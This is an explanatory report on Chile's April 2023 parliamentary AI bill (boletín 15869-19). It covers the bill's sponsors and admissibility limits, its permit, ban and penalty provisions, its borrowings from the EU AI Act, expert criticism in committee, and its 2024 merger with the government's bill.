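# Chile's April 2023 parliamentary bill on artificial intelligence (boletín 15869-19)

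## Who filed the bill in April 2023, and why

Eight members of Chile's Chamber of Deputies filed boletín 15869-19, a bill on artificial intelligence, on 24 April 2023. Its fifteen articles would have required anyone to get permission from a National AI Commission before developing, selling, distributing or using an AI system in Chile. The Chamber never voted on the bill separately. In 2024 Congress merged it with a bill from the government of President Gabriel Boric, and the merged bill was still before the Senate in November 2026.

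### How a bill moves through Chile's Congress

A bill in Chile needs the approval of both chambers of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, and keeps one number, its boletín, throughout. The Senado de Chile's *Glosario Legislativo (ilustrado)* (2022) calls a bill from the President a message (mensaje) and a bill from legislators a motion (moción). The 2023 bill was a motion, which at most ten deputies may sign under Article 65 of the constitution.

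A committee studies the bill first, usually with outside experts, and reports to the full chamber. Members then decide only whether to accept the idea of legislating, which Chileans call approval in general. If they do, they debate the articles one by one in a second round. The other chamber repeats the process, and the first chamber accepts or rejects any changes it makes.

Article 65 also gives the President exclusive initiative (iniciativa exclusiva), which means that only the President may propose laws on certain subjects. The Constitute Project's *Chile 1980 (rev. 2021)* (2021) lists these subjects in English, including taxes, the state's finances, and the creation of public services and paid public posts, along with their functions and powers. Deputies may therefore propose rules for AI companies, but only the President may propose a new public agency to enforce them.

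Under the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Ley Orgánica Constitucional del Congreso Nacional* (1990), the law that governs Congress's procedure, the president of the chamber declares such a motion inadmissible before any committee sees it. The full chamber can reverse that decision. A committee can still declare an admitted motion inadmissible later.

The bill's sponsors, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023), explained in the last numbered point of the preamble to *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* that they had left out some features of the National AI Commission to keep the bill admissible. They had originally wanted to place the commission under the Ministry of Science and specify who would sit on it.

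An unstamped copy of *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024) on the legal news site Diario Constitucional appears to be the earlier draft. In that version, the ministry "will create" the Commission, the science minister chairs it, and its unpaid members are nominated by the science committees of both chambers and the council of university rectors. The text that the deputies filed omits the ministry, the members and the verb "create". Its Article 5 begins with a Commission that "will be responsible for" five tasks, as if the Commission already existed.

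This fix was weak because the constitutional rule covers the functions and powers of a public service as well as its creation, and the filed text still gave five functions to a body that no law had set up. It was enough to get the motion into committee, but the deputies could not add the missing agency later. Article 24 of the organic law also bars members of Congress from proposing amendments on reserved subjects, so only the President could propose creating it.

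In June 2023, Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica y las tecnologías conexas* (2023), a summary from a legislative tracker at the medical faculty of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, reproduced the ministry and the appointment rules from the discarded draft as part of the proposed bill. Readers who rely on it will think the motion settled more about the Commission than it did.

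Under article 17 A of the organic law, the full chamber may merge bills when a committee proposes it, provided that they are all in that chamber and still in their first stage, and that their central ideas are directly related. The motion met the first-stage condition because it had not advanced past it. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024) lists the two bills as merged and notes that the committee had issued no report as of 1 August 2024.

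### The eight sponsors

Congress stamped the motion at 17:21 on 24 April 2023. The Chamber formally presented it two days later, at session 25, and sent it to the committee on the future, science, technology, knowledge and innovation (the Future committee). Both dates are cited as the start of the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Chile* (2023), an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 26 April.

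| Deputy | Party | Seat on the Future committee, June 2023 | Also signed the May 2023 motion on AI fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Aedo | Christian Democratic Party | Chair | Yes |
| Tomás Lagomarsino | Independent | Member | Yes |
| Karen Medina | Partido de la Gente | No | Yes |
| Cosme Mellado | Radical Party | No | No |
| Erika Olivera | Independent | Member | Yes |
| Rubén Darío Oyarzo | Partido de la Gente | Member | Yes |
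| Marisela Santibáñez | Communist Party | No | No |
| Nelson Venegas | Socialist Party | No | No |

The bill's eight sponsors came from a wide range of parties. Santibáñez, Venegas and Mellado belonged to parties in Boric's governing coalition. Aedo's Christian Democrats were a centrist party outside it, and the Partido de la Gente is a populist party that fits neither of Chile's traditional blocs. None of the eight belonged to Renovación Nacional or the Unión Demócrata Independiente (UDI), the two established parties of the right. Nothing suggests that the government was involved in the bill.

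The sponsors' committee seats probably mattered as much as their parties. Four of the thirteen members of the Future committee had signed the motion, including the chair. A motion from ordinary deputies can easily sit in a committee without anyone taking it up, but this one had supporters there from the first day.

Tomás Lagomarsino appears to have been the lead author. His name, with the title of doctor, is the only one typed at the foot of the motion, and the same is true of the earlier draft. The official list of sponsors is alphabetical, so it does not show who led. The typed name is reasonable evidence that he drafted the text, but it gives little indication of what the other seven sponsors contributed.

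### The reasons in the preamble

Chilean bills open with numbered considerations that give the sponsors' reasons. Those in this bill combine two legal arguments with three news items from early 2023.

The sponsors' first legal argument concerns the National AI Policy, which the Ministry of Science had presented in October 2021. They called the policy a great advance but objected that it lay outside the legal framework. It gave ministries a shared understanding of AI, but it did not bind companies or give officials the power to inspect or forbid anything. The sponsors intended the motion to add powers of control, authorisation and supervision.

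The government was separately revisiting the policy in 2023, the year the deputies filed their bill. In the message that opens the government's own bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024) traced the policy to a diagnosis that a group of ministries presented in 2019. It reported that the Ministry of Science started updating the policy in 2023, after a review under UNESCO's readiness assessment for AI in which more than 300 people took part. According to the message, the review also showed the need for new regulation.

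The sponsors based their second legal argument on Law 21.383, a constitutional reform also of October 2021. It added a clause requiring scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. The clause also requires legislators to set requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The sponsors wanted this to be the guiding principle of their bill and of later rules.

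The clause is useful as a mandate to legislate because it explicitly calls for a statute. But it is a loose basis for this particular bill, because it focuses especially on devices that read or alter the brain, and none of the bill's fifteen articles mentions brain activity. The closest provision is a ban on systems that use subliminal techniques to change a person's behaviour in harmful ways.

The bill then cites three news items. In April 2023 a media outlet in Kuwait published a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. In January a Colombian judge decided a constitutional rights claim on the basis of answers from ChatGPT, which set off a debate about due process and equality before the law. In March the Chilean prosecution service (Fiscalía) announced a system that would use criminal records to find patterns in crime.

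These examples are not equally strong reasons for a law. The sponsors mentioned the Kuwaiti presenter as a sign that the international debate had intensified, but did not say what harm it had done. The Colombian case is more serious because a person's rights were at stake, but the motion did not deal with it directly. Its list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps to investigate or interpret facts in a criminal trial. Using AI in a non-criminal claim like the Colombian one would have counted as high risk only under a general clause for uses with equally grave effects on fundamental rights.

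The prosecution service's plan matters most of the three because it was Chilean and official, and concerned people whom the state might investigate or charge. Here the bill's articles do match the concern, since the high-risk list includes systems that estimate whether someone will commit a crime or reoffend. The sponsors added that other AI systems were already in use in Chilean public bodies and private firms, but gave no examples.

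The sponsors' separate reasons served a broader aim, which they called an area of "digital sovereignty". They wanted the Chilean state itself to debate the ethics and law of AI and deal with its risks. They also wrote that regulation should not unduly hinder the technology or disproportionately raise the cost of bringing it to market. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that would have required every developer, supplier and user to seek prior authorisation from the Commission.

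The preamble lists civil liability and intellectual property among the matters the bill would regulate, but the articles do not go as far. None specifies who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system, and intellectual property appears only in a duty of confidentiality for those who handle applications.

### The status of the EU AI Act

The sponsors openly modelled the bill on the European Union's AI Act. In the preamble, they wrongly stated that the EU, "through its Parliament", had adopted the regulation in 2021.

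In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act and sent it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Both had to agree before it could become law. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022. The Parliament had not yet settled its own when the Chilean deputies filed their motion in April 2023; the responsible committees voted on 11 May and the full Parliament on 14 June. The Act received final approval in 2024 and entered into force on 1 August of that year.

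Pulso Legislativo FADMED repeated the slip in June 2023 and again in the summary dated 1 August 2024, the day the real Act took effect.

The deputies were borrowing from a two-year-old draft that the European institutions were still rewriting, which affects how far the European precedent supports the motion. The preamble would have led readers to think that the European law was already in operation and that its effects could be examined. The draft also predated the release of ChatGPT, the product at the centre of the Colombian case.

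### A second motion in May 2023

Three weeks later, on 15 May, nine deputies filed a separate and much shorter motion, boletín 15935-07, on the criminal misuse of AI. Aedo, Lagomarsino, Medina, Olivera and Oyarzo had also signed the April bill. The other four were the independents Francisco Pulgar and Joanna Pérez, Gaspar Rivas of the Partido de la Gente, and Daniel Lilayu of the UDI. Lilayu was from the established right, which had no signatories on the April bill.

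Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Modifica el Código Penal para sancionar el mal uso* (2023) reproduces the single article of a separate bill, which would make three changes to the Penal Code's treatment of fraud. The first adds AI to the deceptions listed in article 468, alongside false names and imaginary businesses. The other two extend article 469 to people who commit fraud by means of AI, and to people who build, program or use an AI system to defraud someone. The bill does not depend on a licence or a new public body, so it avoided the difficulty over exclusive initiative that had forced the April bill's sponsors to cut their text.

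The bill's sponsors wanted a debate on whether AI systems could themselves bear criminal responsibility. They cited a 2017 European Parliament resolution, wrongly saying that it had created a legal category of "electronic person". Parliament had only asked the European Commission to consider such a category, as a long-term option for the most autonomous robots, in the context of civil liability for damage. The bill's proposed changes to the Penal Code, however, would punish only the people who use the technology.

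The Chamber sent this motion to the Future committee as well, with the constitution and justice committee to review it next. Six of the Future committee's thirteen members had signed it.

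## What the bill would have required

*Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, which the eight deputies filed on 24 April 2023, would have required every AI system to have permission from the National AI Commission (the Commission). The Commission would have rated each system's risk, refused permission for those in the unacceptable-risk class and set conditions for those in the high-risk class.

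### What counted as an AI system

Article 2 defines an AI system by the way people build it. Software qualifies if its developers used at least one technique from three families:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- methods based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems
- statistical methods, Bayesian estimation (which revises a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation.

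The last family is very wide. Under it, AI systems would have included a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures, which uses a statistical method, and a courier's route planner, which uses optimisation.

According to the preamble, the bill offers a single definition of AI that can last. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial en las relaciones de consumo*, a law thesis at the University of Chile, objected that a list of current techniques would make it hard for the law to keep up. They preferred the approach of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 United States bill that covers automated processes without trying to define AI. That approach would stay current longer, but it would not have narrowed the Chilean definition.

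Article 2 also defines who the rules apply to. A developer is anyone who develops an AI system, a provider is anyone who seeks to sell or distribute one, even for free, and a user is anyone who uses one. Each can be a person or an organisation.

### Banned and high-risk systems

Article 3 bans four kinds of AI system, which it classes as an unacceptable risk. Two are banned if they cause or are likely to cause physical or psychological harm. These are systems that change people's behaviour through subliminal techniques and systems that exploit vulnerabilities a group has because of age or disability. The third kind is social scoring by public authorities, in which officials rate people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality and treat them unfairly as a result. The fourth is remote biometric identification in places open to the public, whether live or from recordings, such as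 cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database.

Only the ban on biometric identification had exceptions. With a court order, Chile's two police forces, the Carabineros and the Policía de Investigaciones, could have used the technology to search for victims of crime and missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They could also have used it to find or prosecute anyone suspected of an offence in the Penal Code. That code covers petty theft as well as murder, so in practice the court order would have been the main limit on police use.

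Article 4 lists eleven high-risk uses:

- remote biometric identification in private spaces
- managing water, electricity and gas supplies
- deciding access to schools and assessing students
- selecting and hiring workers
- assigning tasks to workers and monitoring their performance and conduct
- assessing people for public benefits and services
- scoring people's credit
- dispatching emergency services and setting their priorities
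- estimating the risk that people will offend, reoffend or become victims of crime
- investigating and interpreting possible crimes in the context of a trial
- managing migration, asylum and border control.

A final clause adds any system whose risks to health, safety or fundamental rights are at least as serious and as likely as those of the listed uses. This would have let the law cover dangers that the deputies had not foreseen. But the developer of a system not on the list, such as software that diagnoses illness, could not have known its class before the Commission ruled.

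### How authorisation would have worked

Articles 6 and 7 set out the procedure:

1. The developer, the provider and the user each apply before they begin, and submit all the technical documentation.
2. The Commission may test the system by feeding it data and putting it in particular situations. Applicants must give it whatever information and access it needs, and those who handle applications must keep the information confidential.
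3. Within 60 calendar days, the Commission approves the application, rejects it or makes observations.
4. An applicant who receives observations has 30 days to answer them, and the Commission then has 30 days to decide. The whole process could therefore take 120 days.
5. A successful applicant receives a certificate valid for five years, and must go through the process again to renew it.
6. If the system changes substantially, the developer, provider and user must all apply again.

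The articles do not define a substantial change, which matters for software updated every few weeks. They provide no appeal and no remedy if the Commission misses a deadline. They also contain no transitional rule for systems Chileans were already using.

The timing is hardest to understand in the case of developers, who would have needed permission before starting work but had to include technical documentation of the system, which did not yet exist, in their application. The Commission could perhaps have accepted a design plan and treated the finished product as a substantial change, but developers would then have had to submit two full applications for every new system.

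For a high-risk system, Article 9 adds nine conditions that the applicant must meet before the Commission grants permission:

1. a plan to reduce risks and control those that remain
2. a plan for managing input data, which includes checks for bias and gaps
3. safeguards to keep input data relevant to the system's purpose
4. automatic logs of events while the system runs
5. a quality management system
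6. instructions that cover the system's abilities and limits, human oversight, maintenance and expected lifetime
7. effective human oversight, with a suitable interface and a button to start, interrupt and shut down the system
8. adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
9. resistance to outsiders' attempts to tamper with the system.

The bias check has a gap because Article 2 defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output. This covers what people feed into a finished system, but the articles never mention the data developers use to train it. A system that learned a prejudice from old records could therefore satisfy the literal wording of the second condition.

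### Disclosure, incidents and penalties

Some duties would have applied at every level of risk. Under Article 10, developers, providers and users would have had to ensure that people knew when they were interacting with an AI system. They would also have had to take steps to tell audiences when AI had generated or altered images, sound or video that could pass as authentic. This second duty would not have covered text.

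Article 11 would have required developers, providers and users to report any serious incident or malfunction to the Commission. A serious incident is one that causes, or could cause, death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or grave and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission would then have told the system's developers, providers and users that the system was suspended. The Commission would have had 15 calendar days to lift the suspension or withdraw the authorisations.

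The article does not define "malfunction" and makes no exception for essential services. Under a literal reading, a minor fault at one water company could have forced every other company using the same software to switch it off. Companies would also have had a reason not to report small faults.

The Commission had to keep a public register of all applications, including rejected ones, and of reported incidents and its decisions on them.

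Article 14 set a fine of 200 UTM, an inflation-linked Chilean unit of account, for breaking the law. In April 2023 this was roughly 12.5 million pesos, or US$15,500. The fine would double to 400 UTM for anyone who failed to report a serious incident or gave the Commission inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information, and who would also lose their authorisation. The amounts did not vary with the offender's size.

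Under Article 15, developing, distributing, selling or using a banned system would have carried a sentence of "presidio mayor en su grado mínimo", a prison term of five years and one day to ten years. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri questioned how much this would deter anyone, since companies usually build and sell such systems. Article 15 does not specify who in a company would be liable.

### A worked example: software that screens CVs

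Suppose a supermarket chain in Santiago wants software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A foreign firm built it by training a model on past hiring decisions, and a Chilean reseller sells it.

The software uses machine learning, so it is an AI system, and selecting workers is on the high-risk list. The reseller needs permission as a provider, and the supermarket needs it as a user. The foreign firm probably does not need permission to develop the software, because Article 6 covers development on Chilean territory.

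The supermarket applies on 1 March. It must submit the full technical documentation, which it can get only from the foreign firm. The Commission has until 30 April to respond and might test the software with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the Commission makes observations on 30 April, the supermarket has until 30 May to answer and the Commission has until 29 June to decide. These dates assume that all the periods run in calendar days.

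Because the system is high risk, the supermarket must also meet the nine conditions. It has to show that software it did not build is accurate and secure, keeps logs and has a shutdown button. It must plan for bias in the CVs it receives, but the bill's literal wording does not cover the old hiring decisions that shaped the model.

If the Commission approved, the supermarket could use the software for five years. Job applicants might never learn of it, because it works in the background and the disclosure duty covers only systems meant to interact with people. A chatbot that interviewed applicants, for example, would have to identify itself as AI.

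A year later, the foreign firm replaces the model. If that is a substantial change, the reseller and the supermarket must both apply again. The supermarket notices that the new version ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Discrimination is not among the harms that define a serious incident, so the duty to report depends on whether the fault counts as a malfunction. If it does, every employer in Chile that uses the software must stop using it for up to 15 days while the Commission investigates.

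The supermarket would have owed 200 UTM if it had used the software without permission. It would have owed 400 UTM and lost its authorisation if it had given the Commission misleading documents.

### Would a chatbot user have needed a permit?

Read literally, the bill would have required people to apply before asking ChatGPT to draft a letter. ChatGPT is software built with machine learning, and Article 2 counts anyone who uses an AI system as a user. Article 6 requires every user to apply first, with no exception for private use, free services or low risk. The person would have had to send the Commission technical documentation that only OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, possesses. The application would then have appeared in the public register.

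The bill's articles suggest that developers, providers and users would each have needed their own authorisation, even for the same product. Article 11 refers to authorisations granted to all three, and Article 6 requires all three to apply again after a substantial change. However, the preamble describes a register of authorised systems, which could mean that a single approval covers everyone who uses the same product.

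The European Commission's *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021), the draft of the EU's AI Act, excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a user. The Chilean definition omits that exclusion. The deputies probably introduced this problem when they adapted the European draft, since they are unlikely to have wanted to license private letter-writing.

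### What the deputies took from the EU proposal

Much of the motion repeats the official Spanish version of the EU proposal, in places word for word. The list of techniques matches the one in the European Commission's *Anexos de la Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021). The motion also repeats the definitions of input data and serious incident, most of the wording of the bans, and many of the high-risk conditions. The deputies shortened the list of high-risk uses, leaving out road traffic and lie detectors, for example. They also left out the separate rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

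Unlike the Chilean bill's definition of AI, the EU proposal's required that software be able to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri nevertheless called the two definitions identical. The EU proposal would also have let the European Commission update the list of techniques itself, whereas Chile would have needed a new law.

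| Matter | European Commission's 2021 proposal | The motion |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | High-risk systems only, usually through the provider's own check | All systems, through a state permit |
| Who applies | The provider | Developer, provider and user |
| Biometric identification in public places | Bans live use by law enforcement, with exceptions for listed serious offences | Bans live and delayed use by anyone, with police exceptions for any offence in the Penal Code |
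| Risks equivalent to the listed ones | A test for adding uses to the list | Automatically high risk |
| Data checked for bias | Training, validation and test data | Input data |
| Stopping a system | A button or a similar procedure | A button |
| Heaviest penalty | Fine of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Prison |

The bill's largest addition to the European proposal was universal authorisation. Under the European proposal, the provider of CV-screening software would have checked its own quality system, documentation and design process against the rules, and an employer would not have needed a permit to use the software. Providers of certain low-risk systems would have faced transparency rules or could have followed the high-risk rules voluntarily, according to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021).

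The EU proposal used risk classes to keep most systems free of heavy obligations, whereas in the motion everyone had to apply, and the classes determined only what happened next. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri missed this difference when they wrote that lower-risk systems would mainly be left to self-regulation, which describes the European design better than the Chilean one.

The deputies also left out provisions that softened the European rules. The EU proposal required a way to appeal against decisions on certificates, and it largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design or purpose changed significantly. It provided for supervised environments where companies could test new systems. It also waived disclosure duties where the use of AI was obvious and, for altered images and sound, where free expression or artistic freedom required it.

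The preamble's promise not to raise costs disproportionately contradicts its call for universal permits, partly because the deputies took the promise almost verbatim from the European Commission's explanation of its own proposal. The Commission was describing a law limited to minimum requirements, but the deputies proposed a much more demanding system.

The motion's title and aims probably also come from European texts. The title refers to "robotics and related technologies", a phrase from a European Parliament resolution of October 2020 on the ethics of AI. The stated aims include ethics, civil liability, intellectual property, and the use of AI in criminal justice, education, culture and the audiovisual sector. The European Commission's explanation lists the same subjects in the same order, as topics of the Parliament's separate work on AI. None of the motion's articles regulates robotics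 or civil liability.

The bill did not cover liability, and this gap mattered more in Chile than in Europe. As Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri pointed out, the AI Act did not cover liability either, but the EU had separate proposals on compensation for harm caused by AI. Chile had not adapted its liability rules.

### A Commission with no members

The whole system depended on a Commission that the filed text did not set up. The earlier draft of *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* had assigned the Commission a ministry and members, but the deputies removed both to keep the bill admissible.

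Both versions give the Commission the same five tasks: ruling on applications, recommending better regulation, publishing an annual report, keeping the register and ruling on incidents. Neither version gives it the power to impose the fines in Article 14, or names another authority to do so.

Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri criticised the plan for unpaid members because the work would be difficult and constant. They were quoting the earlier draft, as the filed text has no such clause. Their concern about capacity applies even more strongly to the filed text, which does not provide for any members.

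If Congress had passed the filed text unchanged, Article 6 would have required a permit that nobody could issue. Taken literally, the article would have made it unlawful to start using any AI system in Chile until the President proposed, and Congress approved, a body to run the permit process.

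## What experts told the committee, 2023–2024

The Future committee heard experts on the motion but never voted on it separately. On 31 May 2024 the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said in the slides *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* that the committee had heard about 100 experts over eight months.

Etcheverry's figure is hard to confirm. A committee normally lists its witnesses in its report to the full chamber, and this one had issued no report by August 2024. She did not name the witnesses or say which eight months she meant. She was also presenting the government's bill, which gave her a reason to stress how widely Congress had consulted. The figure is still plausible. In *Cooling down AI regulation controversies*, Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 sessions on AI legislation from 2023 and 2024, some of them in the Senate.

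The committee had approved the merged bill by June 2025, according to the minutes of a business association's meeting (Cámara de Comercio de Santiago, *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025*, 2025). The motion's slow progress was not unusual. In *Regulación de IA en Chile*, Álvarez and Mena (2024) counted five bills with AI in their titles at the end of 2023, including one on identity theft and one on reading mammograms. None had advanced by the middle of 2024.

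### Who gave evidence

Gonzalo Acuña, who researches neural networks at the University of Santiago, spoke to the committee on 27 September 2023. In his slides, *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (Acuña, 2023), he accepted the bill's aim of preventing harm from AI but wanted to remove the National AI Commission. María Paz Hermosilla, who directs a public-sector data laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, spoke on 16 October. In her slides, *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile* (Hermosilla, 2023), she favoured regulation and wanted the Commission to have proper resources.

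A third critic, the consultant Alejandro Barros, directs an observatory on algorithmic transparency and teaches at the University of Chile. Barros (2023) set out his objections in *Regulando la IA* in October 2023, but his slides do not show whether he presented them to the committee.

Neither witness's slides include a reply from the sponsors, so the sponsors' side of the argument comes mainly from the preamble, which they wrote before the hearings.

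Several later submissions concern the government's bill, so they are not evidence of what experts thought of the motion in 2023. The Corte Suprema (2024), Chile's Supreme Court, gave its opinion on the government's bill on 21 June 2024. In August, Silva Cunich (2024) addressed it for the international recording industry in *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, and the Unión Nacional de Artistas commented on it for Chilean artists' organisations.

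### The definition of AI

Acuña criticised Article 2 for trying to cover present and future AI with a fixed list of today's techniques. He also thought the list was far too broad, because it would cover software built only with statistical tools. Barros argued that the article's errors and imprecision made the whole bill unworkable and could hold back innovation.

Barros had encountered the problem of legal definitions as an expert witness, when a court asked him whether the device in a photograph was a computer. He warned that laws on technology age quickly, citing Chile's 1993 computer crime law, which predates Google and Facebook. He also criticised the 2021 reform on brain activity as a bet on a technology whose development nobody could foresee. The motion's sponsors had cited the same reform as a reason to legislate.

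The sponsors' answer in the preamble was that a single definition could last. They also gave the Commission the task of recommending better rules.

The critics were right that the definition was too broad, but their concern that it would become outdated is less convincing. Its list already covered all machine learning, statistics and optimisation, so it would probably have covered most new techniques too.

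Diez Ringele (2024), in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, thought that the broad definition in the government's bill might help it withstand changes in technology. That definition describes what a system does, so his argument does not apply to the motion's definition, which lists techniques. He mentioned the motion only in a footnote, as a bill that carried out the 2021 constitutional reform.

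Acuña's most specific objection was that a student writing software for a degree project could have needed a permit, because Article 2 calls anyone who develops an AI system a developer. The text supports this reading, as it has no exception for teaching or research. He proposed limiting the law to organisations that put AI into productive use and having university ethics committees, with suitable instructions and funding, oversee research prototypes. This would have solved the problem without changing the rest of the bill.

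### Permission for every system

Acuña feared that the permit process would damage one of the few industries in which he thought Chile could compete internationally. He expected the Commission to take three to six months to process each application while foreign competitors captured the market. He argued that new companies might leave Chile and that the burden would be heaviest for small firms with fairly simple products.

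His estimate is somewhat high for a single application, which could take up to 120 days under the bill's deadlines, but not for a developer who had to apply twice.

He also overstated the advantage for foreign companies, since anyone selling or using their products in Chile would have needed a permit too. But foreign developers could have built and improved their systems abroad without asking the Commission, and sold them elsewhere in the meantime.

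Barros objected to requiring permission before development as well as before sale. He also warned that Article 6 was so imprecise that it could lead to arbitrary decisions and violate people's rights. His warning is justified for ordinary systems. No article gives grounds for rejecting them, so the Commission could have turned down even a harmless spelling checker.

The sponsors' general defence was that the state should control the risks of AI without raising costs disproportionately. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri's thesis on consumer protection lends this some support. They argued that specialist control could make AI safer and more reliable, and they welcomed the risk classes because equal duties for every system would impose unjustified costs on some providers. That is a good argument for risk classes, but it also counts against a permit that even the least risky systems would need.

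### The Commission's workload and skills

Acuña doubted that the Commission could cope, even if the law exempted universities. Companies constantly fix their models, change the data and improve their methods. He asked whether the Commission would have to approve every modification, perhaps every week or month.

The bill required this only for substantial changes and did not define that term. Acuña also thought five years was too long for a certificate because the system would probably be obsolete before then. Shorter certificates would have meant more renewals, adding to the workload he was worried about.

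He thought it implausible that the Commission would ever have the skills to assess the enormous AI systems that foreign companies build. Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri were more hopeful and liked the Commission's power to test a system, which would let it judge the system's actual danger as well as the type of technology. That power would have been useful only if the Commission had people who could run the tests.

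Barros argued that the sponsors had not considered the effort needed to put every AI project before an expert committee. He added that accreditation would be even harder because many platforms are international and only their use is local.

Hermosilla offered a way to keep the Commission. She agreed with Claudia López, a researcher at the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, that it needed resources and members from several disciplines. This would have met part of the objection about skills, although only the President could have proposed it. Even with better funding, Congress would have had to drop the universal permit to reduce the number of applications.

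### Prison, fines and punishment after harm

Barros called the penalties in Articles 14 and 15 disproportionate. His criticism is strongest for Article 15, which would have punished even the use of a banned system with more than five years in prison. A shopkeeper who used remote face recognition at the entrance could have faced that sentence even if nobody was harmed. The criticism is weaker for Article 14, because its fines were small for a large company.

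Barros's criticism is compatible with Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri's doubt that prison would deter companies, because a sentence can be harsh on an individual without affecting the company.

Acuña wanted Congress to replace the Commission with clearly defined crimes, and to punish developers after someone had reported real damage. He thought the motion was too concerned with the dangers of AI, and proposed writing a bill that promoted its development. He also proposed teaching people at school and university how to protect themselves from AI.

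Punishment after harm would have spared developers the wait for a permit, but it works badly when people do not know that an AI system has affected them. Hermosilla told the committee that 80% of the systems a study had found in Chilean public bodies were opaque. Someone who loses a benefit because of such a system may have no reason to report it. Under the permit scheme, the Commission could have examined a system before anyone complained.

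### What the critics found missing

Hermosilla wanted Congress to prioritise a separate reform of the data protection law. According to her slides, the reform would let people object to automated decisions that significantly affected them, and get an explanation. It would also require organisations to assess the effects of some uses of personal data beforehand. The motion's preamble mentioned consumers' personal data, but none of its articles gave people these rights.

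Many business and academic figures shared her view about the order of reforms. Before the government filed its bill, Álvarez and Mena held four discussion groups with 20 participants and interviewed five more people. A significant share of the discussion group participants wanted existing laws updated, especially on data protection and cybersecurity, before Congress dealt with AI. Some also feared that smaller companies, without large legal departments, would struggle with several new laws at once. The participants were discussing AI regulation in general, so their comments are only indirect evidence about the motion.

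Hermosilla also wanted to require statistical fairness measurements, such as comparing error rates between groups, for any AI use that affects people. Under the motion, only high-risk applicants had to submit a plan to check input data for bias. Her proposal would have covered the results, where discrimination is easier to see.

Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri wanted companies to explain the purposes and procedures of their AI systems, and wanted the law to provide for audits of algorithms. They wrote that the motion dealt with transparency only by requiring that people know when they were interacting with AI. They overlooked the rule on altered images and sound, which they had quoted earlier, and the public register of applications and incidents. But neither the rule nor the register would have shown a rejected borrower how a credit-scoring system had reached its decision.

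They also criticised the bill for having no rule on cross-border disputes. If a foreign company had built or sold the system that harmed a Chilean consumer, the consumer might have had to prove foreign law in court.

### The Senate's working group

The Senate's committee on future challenges organised a separate working group on how to legislate on AI. Álvarez and Mena reported that it met from September to November 2023, with more than 70 participants in six subgroups. Etcheverry reported more than 100 specialists in five subgroups. The subjects included public policy, training, biased algorithms and generative AI, and some subgroups used the European risk classes. The group had no formal role in the motion, which was still in the Chamber.

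Humeres and colleagues criticized the debate in Congress as a whole. They found that participants often treated AI as a neutral tool, which drew attention away from the responsibility of the people who design and use it. Industry representatives in particular promoted ethical principles instead of state regulation. Many technical experts had ties to companies, and experts from outside computer science had less influence.

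López, whose advice Hermosilla endorsed, appears to have co-written the study, so it is partly an account by someone involved in the debate. But Álvarez and Mena's consultation suggests something similar. Consumer protection, the main subject of Navarrete García and Zúñiga Denegri's criticism, did not emerge as a concern among its participants, who came from government, universities and companies such as Amazon and Siemens.

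### The government's position

The government is not known to have made any statement in 2023 supporting or opposing the motion. The Ministry of Science was updating the National AI Policy at the time, and Hermosilla sat on the ministry's expert committee for that policy. In May 2024, the government filed its own bill instead of amending the motion to create the missing Commission. Etcheverry's slides listed the Chamber's hearings and the Senate's working group as contributions to the government's bill.

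## The government's 2024 bill and the merger of the two

On 7 May 2024, a year after the deputies filed the motion, President Boric's government sent the Chamber its own AI bill, boletín 16821-19. The bill's introductory message, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), mentions the motion once. It lists the Future committee's work during 2023, which had started from the motion, among the bill's antecedents. The list also includes a circular on AI in public offices and the Senate's working group.

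The government did not name the sponsors or attribute any rule to them, but it did name foreign sources. It took its definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and described its approach to risk as similar to that of the EU's AI Act. Radio Nuevo Mundo's report on the launch, *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), lists the same influences, along with UNESCO and the committees of both chambers.

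Eleven ministers signed the bill, as the Unión Nacional de Artistas noted in its comments to the committee. By the government's count, it had 31 permanent articles, about twice as many as the motion.

### The two bills compared

| Matter | The motion (2023) | The government's bill (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A list of techniques | What a system does |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable and high | Unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk |
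| List of high-risk uses | In the law, with a general clause | In a later regulation from the Ministry of Science |
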